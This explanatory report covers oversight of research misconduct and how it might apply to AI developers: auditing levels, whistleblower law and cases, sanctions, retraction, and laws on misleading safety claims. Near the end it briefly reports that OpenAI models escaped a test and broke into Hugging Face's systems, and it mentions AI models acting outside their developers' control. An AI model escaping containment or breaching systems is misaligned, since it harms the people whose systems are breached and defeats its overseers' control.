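A good evaluation requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. EconoTimes also reports her warning that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better. An evaluator who tests only the model could miss this effect.

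### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much checking an evaluator has done. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

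| Level | What the proposal recommends or expects |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice of early 2026, and a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers, with more private information and less reliance on company statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible, so it needs research and trials |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible, but would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company |

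A label of this kind would have made METR's November report easier to interpret. METR had far more private information than most outside evaluators get, which resembles AAL-2, but it looked at one question and depended on the company for its data. It did not claim to have ruled out deception. By this scale, nobody can yet rule out deception by an AI developer, so a favourable outside review does not prove that the developer is honest.

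Brundage and colleagues also suggest rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions, much as a respondent can comment on a draft misconduct report. Auditors would withdraw a conclusion once the facts behind it had changed, which matters when a company replaces its models every few months.

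Somebody would also have to check the auditors. The paper's model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably gain work under such a system, so outsiders should help write the standards.

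Under the proposal, the public would often see only a summary or a redacted report. Boards and executives would receive the full report, and so would regulators in some cases. In the United States this would work only if a regulator had the authority to demand the full report and enough experts to read it. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

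## Whistleblowers

An outside evaluator has to work out where to look, but an employee who ran a test already knows the result. Misconduct cases often start with insiders, such as students or technicians who have seen the raw data. They usually have less power than the person they accuse, and may need a job reference from that person.

### Who counts as a complainant

Under the federal misconduct rule, a complainant is someone who makes an allegation *in good faith*. HHS defines this as a reasonable belief that the allegation is true, given what she knew at the time. She can be wrong and still have the rule's protection, but she loses it if she knew of information that would disprove the allegation, or recklessly disregarded it. Suppose a technician reports that a colleague's readings look invented, and the instrument's log shows that they were real. She acted in good faith if she had never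 seen the log, but not if she had read it and didn't mention it.

A *complainant* can make an allegation in any form, including an email, but must make it directly to an official of the institution or of HHS. A *witness* has relevant information but did not start the case, and the HHS rule protects witnesses too. An *outside critic* works from published material and becomes a complainant only by taking concerns to an official, as the Data Colada bloggers did when they sent their report to Harvard. A *leaker* gives confidential material to a journalist or the public without permission. The rule does not protect a disclosure to a newspaper, even if the leaker is honest and right.

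HHS requires institutions to take "all reasonable and practical steps" to protect complainants' jobs and reputations and shield them from retaliation. Until it makes its final decision, an institution may reveal a complainant's name only to people who, in its judgment, need to know it, such as a journal editor. It has to keep the name secret only "to the extent possible", and in a laboratory of four people the respondent can often guess who complained.

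The institution also decides what counts as a reasonable step, whether the complainant gets an adviser, and what happens to a manager who retaliates. The rule doesn't let her claim compensation and leaves retaliation to other laws. One of these protects employees of HHS contractors and grantees who report wrongdoing to the department's inspector general (HHS-OIG, *Whistleblower Protection Information*). In 1993 Congress also told institutions to protect people who complain in good faith that the response to an allegation was inadequate. The Office of Research Integrity's older guidelines, *Handling Misconduct*, encouraged institutions to follow this law but noted that no regulation had yet put it into effect.

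### What happens to complainants

The main evidence on how whistleblowers fare is a 1995 study for ORI, in which the Research Triangle Institute questioned 68 of them. The Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity* reports that more than two-thirds suffered some consequence. Two in five came under pressure to drop the allegation or faced a counter-accusation of misconduct. Colleagues ostracised one in four, and one in five lost research support. The Online Ethics Center's *Whistleblowing* reports that about 10 per cent suffered serious consequences, such as losing a job. That is about seven people, so even if the sample was representative, the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 20 per cent.

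Whistleblowers had most of their trouble during the investigation. In the long run, most reported little effect on their careers, and three-quarters of those who suffered retaliation said they would not hesitate to report misconduct again.

The study could not include people who had kept quiet. Gallup later asked 2,212 scientists about misconduct they had suspected between 2003 and 2005. A fifth of them wrote that protecting whistleblowers was the most important way to encourage reports, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Reporting Suspected Research Misconduct in Biomedical and Behavioral Research*. CAUT's *Survey Exposes Surprisingly High Rates of Research Fraud Among US Scientists* reports the researchers' estimate that there could be up to 2,325 possible cases a year, with about 58 per cent reaching university officials. On those figures, nearly 1,000 possible cases a year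 would not reach officials.

ORI wanted to follow up the 1995 study, but officials had come to read the confidentiality rules so strictly that ORI could not give researchers a list of past complainants. This strict reading of rules meant to protect whistleblowers made it harder to find out whether whistleblowers were safe. Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) instead interviewed research integrity officers at 102 universities and colleges for *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*. Two-thirds of the officers said they discuss protection from retaliation when they first meet a complainant. Only a quarter said they discuss the experience of retaliation itself, and a third said they explain that the institution's lawyer works first for the institution.

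Of 70 officers who answered questions about difficult situations, 27 per cent had dealt with a respondent who retaliated against a complainant, and 21 per cent with a complainant whose colleagues ostracised her. Most of them transferred the complainant to another job. This can get her out of a hostile laboratory, but she may have to give up her project while the person she accused keeps his.

Junior staff may be the most likely to decide against complaining, though the numbers are too small to prove much. Of the 77 officers who had handled a complaint, 18 said the latest one came from someone in a junior post. Another 11 officers had met only people who considered complaining but didn't, and 6 of those officers described someone junior.

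### The young researchers who reported Diederik Stapel

Diederik Stapel was a prominent social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He often told students that he had arranged an experiment for them, for example in a school, and then gave them the finished data. In 2010 a graduate student noticed anomalies in some of these data and asked for the original records. Stapel said he no longer had them.

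The student and two other young researchers spent months collecting evidence. Stapel had become dean, so they could not easily take it to the dean's office. In August 2011 they went to the head of their department, who told the university's rector. Stapel soon admitted inventing data, and Tilburg dismissed him. Committees at the three universities where he had worked eventually established fraud in 55 of his papers.

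The Tilburg committee found that young researchers had raised suspicions about Stapel three times before and that two professors had also had doubts, but nobody had followed these up. The successful complainants had more evidence, and they found a senior person who took it seriously. They also complained as a group, so nobody could dismiss the complaint as one student's grudge. The committee did not publish their names.

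### Suing on the government's behalf

In 2012 Joseph Thomas, a young biologist at Duke University, moved to a laboratory that measured how the lungs of mice react to pollutants. His colleague Erin Potts-Kant's results seemed too good to him, and other technicians often could not reproduce them. In 2013 police arrested her for spending laboratory money on herself, and Duke dismissed her. She later pleaded guilty to embezzlement. According to Business North Carolina's *Deceit at Duke*, Duke began to investigate her data, but Thomas doubted that it would do so properly, so he sued in 2013.

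Joseph Thomas used the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army. Its *qui tam* provisions let a private person, called a *relator*, sue on the government's behalf when someone has obtained federal money dishonestly. John Thomas, who is Joseph's brother and was one of his lawyers, writes in *Lessons from the Duke University Case* that the relator must show that a false claim was made knowingly, was material to the government's decision to pay, and caused a loss. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the relator does not have to prove a plan to defraud.

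The relator files the complaint in federal court *under seal*, which keeps it secret from the public and at first from the defendant. She also gives her evidence to the Department of Justice, which has 60 days to investigate but usually gets extensions, often for years. The department then either takes over the case or leaves the relator to pursue it. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator normally gets 15 to 25 per cent of the money if the government takes over and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. An employer who punishes an employee for bringing such a case may have to reinstate her and pay double her lost wages.

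The *Amended Complaint* (2016) in Thomas's case named Duke, its health system, Potts-Kant and the head of the laboratory as defendants. The government left Thomas to pursue the case, and his lawyers took sworn testimony from more than 50 scientists. In 2019 Duke agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used falsified or fabricated data in connection with 30 federal grants. Thomas received 30 per cent of this, $33.75 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million*. His suit concerned grants worth more than $200 million, so Duke could in theory have owed over $600 million. The settlement did not determine liability, but Duke's president said it resulted mainly from "willful misconduct" in one laboratory. Potts-Kant declined to talk to Business North Carolina about her work.

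Thomas waited about six years for the money. He left Duke in 2014 because, according to his brother, the atmosphere had become poisonous, and he spent a year without work. Some whistleblowers get nothing. Hill's *Reducing Whistleblower Risk* describes her 14-year attempt to prove that a colleague had fabricated data. A second observer also believed the data were fabricated, but neither her university nor ORI found misconduct, and she lost a False Claims Act suit.

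The relator can be an outsider. In January 2024 Sholto David, the biologist who had screened *Toxicology Reports*, published a blog post about suspicious images in dozens of papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. In April he filed a sealed complaint that listed 95 studies and linked some of them to particular federal grants. Dana-Farber settled for $15 million in December 2025, and David received $2.625 million, or 17.5 per cent. The case took 20 months, while a lawyer quoted in Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) says that such cases usually take at least three years.

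Dana-Farber admitted that researchers had used six grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images. Some images were reused to represent different mice or times, and others were rotated or stretched. It also admitted that another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed an article without disclosing problems in its images. The Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* adds that the institute got credit for cooperating, partly because it volunteered further allegations. The settlement, like Duke's, did not determine liability.

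Part of the settlement concerned a senior researcher who had not supervised the others closely enough. Careless supervision is not misconduct under the federal definition, but here it helped cost the institution millions. David's lawyer, Eugenie Reich, said that part of the case was about "flawed data" rather than fraud or misconduct.

Reich also said that most of the evidence was already public. Under the False Claims Act, courts generally dismiss a suit based on allegations that have already appeared in the news or a federal report, unless the whistleblower has important information of her own. David added to the public evidence by finding the pattern across dozens of papers and tracing their funding.

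Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026) attributes about $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion total to whistleblower suits, including $2.3 billion from cases the government had declined to take over. Most of the total came from health care fraud, so research remains a small part of it.

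The provisions may not survive in their present form. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that they violated the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. An appeals court rejected that argument in September 2026 but sent two other constitutional objections back to the judge, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* notes that three Supreme Court justices have encouraged challenges.

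The Act could apply to an AI developer that sells its models to federal agencies. An employee might have a case if the company knowingly gave an agency a false test result that influenced the purchase. Misleading the public in a system card would not be enough, because the government would have lost no money.

### Lawsuits against critics and anonymous comments

Critics can also be sued. Francesca Gino sued the Data Colada bloggers as well as Harvard, and although a judge dismissed her claims against the bloggers in 2024, supporters had by then donated more than $300,000 for their defence. A critic with less support might have deleted the post. Many American states have laws that help courts dismiss weak lawsuits over public debate early, but a critic may still need a lawyer to win that dismissal.

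Some critics avoid this risk by staying anonymous. On the website PubPeer, anyone can comment on a published paper without giving a name. In 2014 the cancer researcher Fazlul Sarkar sued anonymous commenters, saying their remarks about his papers were defamatory and had cost him a job at another university. A Michigan appeals court ruled in 2016 that PubPeer did not have to identify them.

Readers can check an anonymous comment that two images are identical by looking at the images. An anonymous post claiming that an AI company left a bad result out of its system card is much harder to check, because the logs are private. Officials may also be unable to ask an anonymous complainant where the evidence is. Only 13 of the 357 formal cases that ORI and its predecessor opened between 1989 and 1997 came from anonymous complainants, and a smaller share of these than of the others seems to have ended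 in a finding of misconduct.

### Confidentiality agreements at AI companies

Outsiders often depend on what current and former employees are free to tell them. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused, even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

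Sam Altman said he had not known about the share provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that other OpenAI agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

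A promise not to criticise a company is different from a promise to protect its secrets. A developer has good reasons to stop employees from publishing a model's weights or the answers to a biological weapons test, but much less reason to stop them from saying that its safety testing was rushed.

### Where AI employees can report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, contains the first American whistleblower protections written for employees of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

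| | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Office channel | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's law on frontier AI | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, certain security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
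| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The AI Office; EU law also protects reports to employers and national authorities | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or a manager |
| Does a misleading but lawful safety claim qualify? | Only if it hides a danger of this kind | Possibly, if it defeats the purpose of the AI Act's rules | Only if it is part of a failure to respond to such a danger |

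SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California bans false statements about such risks, as well as misleading ones unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The employees SB 53 covers can therefore report many misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a flattering coding score usually would not count as one.

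Employees only have to prove that they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, not that they were right. If an employee sues over retaliation, she has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to it. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This favours the employee, since the company knows why it dismissed her and she may have to guess.

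The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on what the company is doing about the problem. Complainants in misconduct cases often want such updates and don't get them. Eleven of the officers in Greene and colleagues' study thought a complainant had wanted more from them during the proceedings, and eight of those eleven thought the complainant wanted news of the case.

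The AI Office's system lets officials exchange messages with anonymous whistleblowers, for example to ask for dates and documents. However, employees may find the EU legal test for a breach hard to apply. It covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as well as unlawful ones, and few people could say with confidence whether a selective system card defeats a rule's purpose.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, with five other senators from both parties listed as sponsors. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill would protect people who report a concern in good faith, even if they cannot prove that anyone broke the law. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue if it did not act. According to congress.wiki's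 *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, she could get her job back with double her lost pay, and no contract could make her give up these rights.

Senator Chuck Grassley's staff report in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups support the bill and argue that AI companies' confidentiality agreements discourage people from going to the government. But LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no progress since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

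### An omitted test result

Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco helps test a model's knowledge of biological weapons ten times. The model reaches the company's danger threshold in seven runs, but the company reports only the lowest score in the system card.

She should first find out why the card omits the other nine runs. If a scoring error spoiled them, the card may be accurate, though it should have mentioned them. If she knows about the error and leaves it out of her complaint, she is no longer acting in good faith. But if her manager tells her only that the lower score "reads better", she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is misleading the public about a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would then protect her if she reported it to the attorney general.

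A colleague who maintains the servers might see the same scores. Assessing risk is not his job, so SB 53's new protections do not cover him. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager with authority to investigate. Neither law covers giving the scores to a journalist. SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. If she took her concern to a METR employee at the next desk, she would depend on the company's promise that staff may speak to METR freely.

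She also has to decide whether to report inside the company first. If the omission was a mistake, a manager can correct the card within a day. If someone is hiding the result, an internal complaint gives that person time to alter the logs before any official takes custody of them. If she has evidence of concealment, she would do better to go straight to the attorney general. In either case, she can write down the date, the model version and where the company keeps the logs, without copying dangerous test answers onto her own laptop.

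The law protects a whistleblower less if the result missing from the system card concerns something milder, such as how often the model flatters users. The omission might still mislead customers badly enough to break consumer law. If it doesn't, she may have no legal protection for reporting it, even though it makes the system card unreliable.

### A contractor with a security agreement

Now suppose the tester is a chemist the developer hired for six weeks. He finds that the model gives useful help with a nerve agent, but the system card later says the model gave none. His contract forbids him from discussing the work with anyone.

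SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover employees, so they probably do not protect a chemist in California who works as a contractor. The federal bill would protect him if Congress passed it. EU law covers contractors, but he would have to report a breach of the AI Act, and he might have trouble enforcing his rights in Europe from California.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives employees and contractors some protection. Companies cannot hold them liable under trade secrets law for disclosing information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. He could therefore give the attorney general the test results despite his contract, provided he reasonably suspected a violation. But the company could stop hiring him, and so could other developers if they heard about his report.

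His position changes if the agreement comes from the government. Some tests of weapons knowledge use classified information, and he could go to prison for giving it to a state attorney general who isn't authorized to receive it. He would have to report to someone who is, such as an inspector general with the right clearance. Developers could make both situations easier by naming, in every testing contract, an official outside the company whom the contractor may always report to. The official would need clearance for the most sensitive tests.

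### Paying for information

None of the three AI measures provides for paying whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so an employee might qualify if a developer misled its investors about safety.

The case for rewards is that a complainant can lose years of income while other people get almost all the benefit. Suppose an employee thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of an award like David's $2.625 million. Her expected reward is $262,500, which would make up for a year without work in many jobs. Someone who invents an accusation might have a 1 in 1,000 chance, worth $2,625. Rewards therefore mostly attract people with real evidence only if investigators are good at telling true accusations from false ones.

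Even honest complaints are often wrong. About 70 per cent of the cases reaching ORI ended in exoneration, according to the Los Angeles Times's account of the 1995 study. If a reward brought in 100 more complaints and 70 of them failed, investigating those 70 would take about 67,000 hours at HHS's estimate of 961 hours a case. Many of the researchers they accused would also suffer, as the earlier survey of cleared scientists found. This work and harm might be justified if the other 30 complaints exposed falsified safety data, but much less so if they exposed badly labelled charts.

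Strategic complaints are harder to deter than invented ones, because they may be true. An employee about to join a competitor could notice a minor omission and wait to report it until the week before a release. An investor who has bet against the company's shares could profit from the headlines even if the complaint failed. Regulators can require complainants to disclose such interests, but should still judge the evidence on its merits. They can also order the company to preserve its records as soon as a complaint looks credible, and ask it to delay the release only if the possible danger justifies that. A rival would then have little to gain from complaining about a trivial fault.

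A percentage reward can also encourage people to wait, since the award grows with the government's losses. The False Claims Act counters this by generally allowing only the first whistleblower to bring a given claim, so anyone who waits could lose the whole award to a colleague. A fixed payment would suit AI safety better, because the most valuable reports arrive before any harm, when there are no losses to take a percentage of. A regulator could pay it after confirming that the company left out or misstated an important result, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

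## Sanctions and correction of the record

When an investigation confirms that a researcher faked a result, her university can dismiss her and a funding agency can cut off her grants, but only the journal can retract her paper. Each can act without waiting for the others. *Report on Research Compliance* describes a journal that retracted a paper on fruit flies' body clocks more than two years before the US Office of Research Integrity found that its author had falsified data in it. He accepted three years of supervision without admitting wrongdoing.

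### Penalties for researchers

The university's penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal. If federal money paid for the work, the funding agency can add its own. According to Science Editor, ORI most often requires supervision of the researcher's work or *certification*, in which someone vouches that her data are authentic. It mostly reserves debarment for researchers who refuse to take part in the investigation. The mix of penalties has varied, and in 2005 ORI debarred six of the eight researchers it found guilty.

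Most penalties last three years. A team including the bioethicist David Resnik and the microbiologist Ferric Fang studied 343 cases that ORI published between 1993 and 2023. Retraction Watch's *What analyzing 30 years of US federal research misconduct sanctions revealed* (2023) reports that 65 per cent of them ended in three years of supervision or a three-year funding ban. Some penalties are much longer. UAMS describes a ten-year ban for a researcher who assembled papers from other people's text and posted them under invented names. In 2026 ORI announced a 15-year ban for Ariel Fernández, a chemist formerly at Rice University, after a judge rejected his appeal.

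The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) adds its own finding in only a small share of the cases in which universities find misconduct. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers 127 cases that ORI closed after an institution had completed an investigation. In 43 of them, ORI agreed with the institution that nobody had committed misconduct. In another 82, the institution had found misconduct but ORI declined to make a finding, for example because it thought the institution's penalties were enough. ORI made findings in the remaining two. In 2024, it made six findings and declined to pursue 43 cases (Martin and Merrill, 2026).

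ORI usually makes about ten findings a year, and the 2025 total was the lowest since at least 2006, according to Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction*. A researcher whose case ORI declines may still lose her job, but her next employer may never hear about the case because ORI publishes names only when it makes a finding.

### The Poehlman case

Eric Poehlman studied ageing and metabolism at the University of Vermont. In 1995 he published a study of 35 women whom he said he had tested twice, six years apart, to see how menopause changed their bodies. He had falsified or fabricated the results for all but three of them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2005) found false data in 17 of his grant applications, which asked for about $11.6 million and brought in about $2.9 million.

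Walter DeNino, a research assistant, reported Poehlman to the university in 2000. During the investigation Poehlman destroyed electronic evidence, gave false testimony and influenced other witnesses to hand over false documents. In 2005 he admitted the fraud and pleaded guilty to making false statements in one grant application, on which NIH had paid out $542,000. He agreed to a lifetime ban on federal research funding and to the retraction or correction of ten articles. He also agreed to pay $16,000 to DeNino's lawyers and $180,000 to the government, about 6 per cent of what the agencies had spent. In 2006 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

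Few researchers go to prison for faking data. Office of Research Integrity records list two earlier criminal cases involving research funded by the Public Health Service. Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who had invented data on treating people with intellectual disabilities, received a sentence of 60 days in jail in 1989. Another researcher received a suspended sentence in 2004.

Dong-Pyou Han of Iowa State University received the longest well-known prison sentence in a scientific misconduct case. He had added human blood components to rabbit blood to make an HIV vaccine seem to work. ORI gave him a three-year funding ban in 2013, which Senator Chuck Grassley complained was too light. Federal prosecutors charged Han the following year, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 57 months. Without Grassley's complaint, Han might have received only the funding ban.

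### Consistency and deterrence

Resnik, Fang and their colleagues concluded that ORI had applied its penalties fairly. Penalties were heavier for researchers who interfered with the investigation, broke an earlier agreement with ORI or had papers to retract, and lighter for those who admitted what they had done. Race, gender and academic rank made no detectable difference.

The study covered only cases in which ORI had made a finding, so it could not test whether ORI selects cases fairly. That selection now matters more than the length of the ban, since ORI declined 82 cases in 2025 and pursued two. Penalties also vary widely between institutions and countries. Retraction Watch describes them as ranging from no penalty to prison and "unevenly applied, to say the least".

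A finding of misconduct seems to damage a researcher's career. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* compared a group of researchers' NIH funding in the five years before and after ORI's reports on them. Their funding fell by 70.5 per cent, from $23.2 million to $6.8 million. The decline began before ORI published its reports, so the bans cannot explain all of it, and the university investigations may have caused some of it. A few researchers recovered completely. The Scientist's *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million* describes a study in which nearly half of the sanctioned researchers published again. Only 8 per cent later received NIH money, but 17 of them together won $101 million.

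These studies followed people who had been caught, so they can't show how many others decided not to cheat. Measuring that would require comparing similar researchers who faced different penalties, but penalties vary little because ORI relies on three-year terms.

A rough calculation suggests that the federal penalty alone is a weak deterrent. By Fanelli's figures, the government catches at most about one offender in 200, so a three-year ban amounts to an expected penalty of at most about five and a half days per offender. University penalties and public disgrace add to the deterrent, but nobody has good figures for either.

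Doubling either the ban or the chance of getting caught would raise that figure to 11 days. Catching more people is better, because each new case also exposes false papers. Long delays probably weaken the deterrent further. Fernández's ban came 17 years after the allegations arose, and ORI barred a former technician at Washington State University years after he had left science.

### Retraction without blame

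The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for journals and publishers, states in its retraction guidelines that the main purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. It tells journals to correct or retract unreliable findings "regardless of whether misconduct is proven". An editor who learns that a paper shows one microscope image under two labels can therefore retract it without deciding whether the author cheated or picked the wrong file.

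COPE updated its retraction guidelines in 2025, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out the choices journals have. A journal publishes a *correction* for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact, and a *retraction* when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. Journals should also retract plagiarised or unethical research, even if the results are correct. If the concerns are serious but the evidence is inconclusive, a journal can publish an *expression of concern*, which warns readers while the investigation continues.

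Editors often postpone a decision until the author's university has finished investigating. Under COPE's new retraction guidelines, they should not wait once they are convinced a paper is seriously flawed. If a credible concern will take several months to resolve, they should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. Andrew Grey, a New Zealand researcher who has exposed many bad papers, told Retraction Watch (*New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*) that the advice to retract "as soon as possible" is too vague. He thinks a journal should publish a retraction notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract.

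Correcting the record can take years. In a 2013 article in *PLOS ONE*, Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang examined more than 2,000 retracted papers and found that the average time from publication to retraction was 33 months. Even proven fraud does not guarantee quick action. Journals retracted the last of Poehlman's false papers in 2017, 12 years after he confessed. When Resnik and his colleagues checked, journals had not retracted 32 of the papers that ORI wanted withdrawn. One journal waited until 2025 to retract Breuning's article on IQ tests, according to Retraction Watch's *More than three decades after misconduct ruling* (2025). The 1987 investigation had concerned his other studies, but it gave editors an obvious reason to check the rest of his work.

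Scientists continue to cite papers after journals retract them. Lab Manager describes a study by Jodi Schneider of the University of Illinois, who tracked citations of a falsified clinical trial from 2005. Other authors were still citing it 11 years after its retraction, and more often than before. Of the 112 later citations whose wording her team could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Retracted trials have also turned up in Cochrane reviews, which doctors use to choose treatments.

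Publicity about a sanction can help correct the record. In March 2026 ORI announced that a former postdoctoral researcher at Mount Sinai in New York had falsified images in reports on a grant. Paul Brookes, who looks for image problems in published papers, read the news and ran the man's other papers through duplicate-detection software. He found a reused image in a 2019 article, which the journal retracted. Nobody can follow up this way when ORI declines a case and publishes no name.

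### Laws that reach a false safety claim

Some laws now cover what AI developers say about safety, although developers do not answer to ORI or journal editors for their system cards.

| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
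| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Much the same statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, including giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (federal) | Deceptive or unfair practices that affect consumers | Usually an order, with fines of more than $50,000 for each later breach |

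California's law comes closest to a misconduct rule for AI companies. An honest but careless claim could break it, because good faith alone does not excuse an unreasonable statement, whereas carelessness is not misconduct in science. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is small for companies of that size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes, and bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

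New York first passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million. It then amended the Act to follow California's law more closely and cut the maximum to $3 million.

The EU's fines are much larger. A fine of 3 per cent would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones. But the penalty for misleading information covers only information that officials have requested. A false sentence in a public system card could lead to a fine only if it broke some other part of the Act.

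Safety frameworks can be so vague that it is hard to prove a statement false. In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when this risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, after other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Those models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI's February argument would be harder to apply to them.

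SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids it to make false statements about doing so. But a regulator can enforce a framework only as far as its wording is clear. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, the company can adopt the easier one and defend its statement as made in good faith. This limit also applies to the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI has since published, which relates its practices to California's law and the EU's code of practice.

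### Deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading safety claim without a law about AI. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, sets out the tests the FTC applies under Section 5. A statement or omission is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

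A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a requirement known as *substantiation*. If a company states in a sales brochure that its AI agents run in isolated environments, it should already have checked that they do. Testing only after the FTC asks doesn't meet the requirement, even if the results support the claim.

The FTC can also challenge a practice as *unfair*, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. General fear of advanced AI would not meet this test.

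The FTC has already applied the substantiation rule to Workado, a small AI company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53 per cent. In 2025 Workado agreed to stop making claims it could not support and to email its customers about the settlement.

A system card is harder to fit into consumer law. Someone who buys a model to help with her accounts may not care how it scored on a virology test, so a false score might not be material to her choice. The people most at risk from a biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer. Section 5 therefore suits false claims about privacy or reliability better than false claims about catastrophic risk, for which state laws like SB 53 matter most.

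### The FTC investigation and the states' lawsuit

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The heads of several AI companies had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord the day before. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer. Ruberry (2026), in *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*, calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports emerged of AI models acting outside their developers' control.

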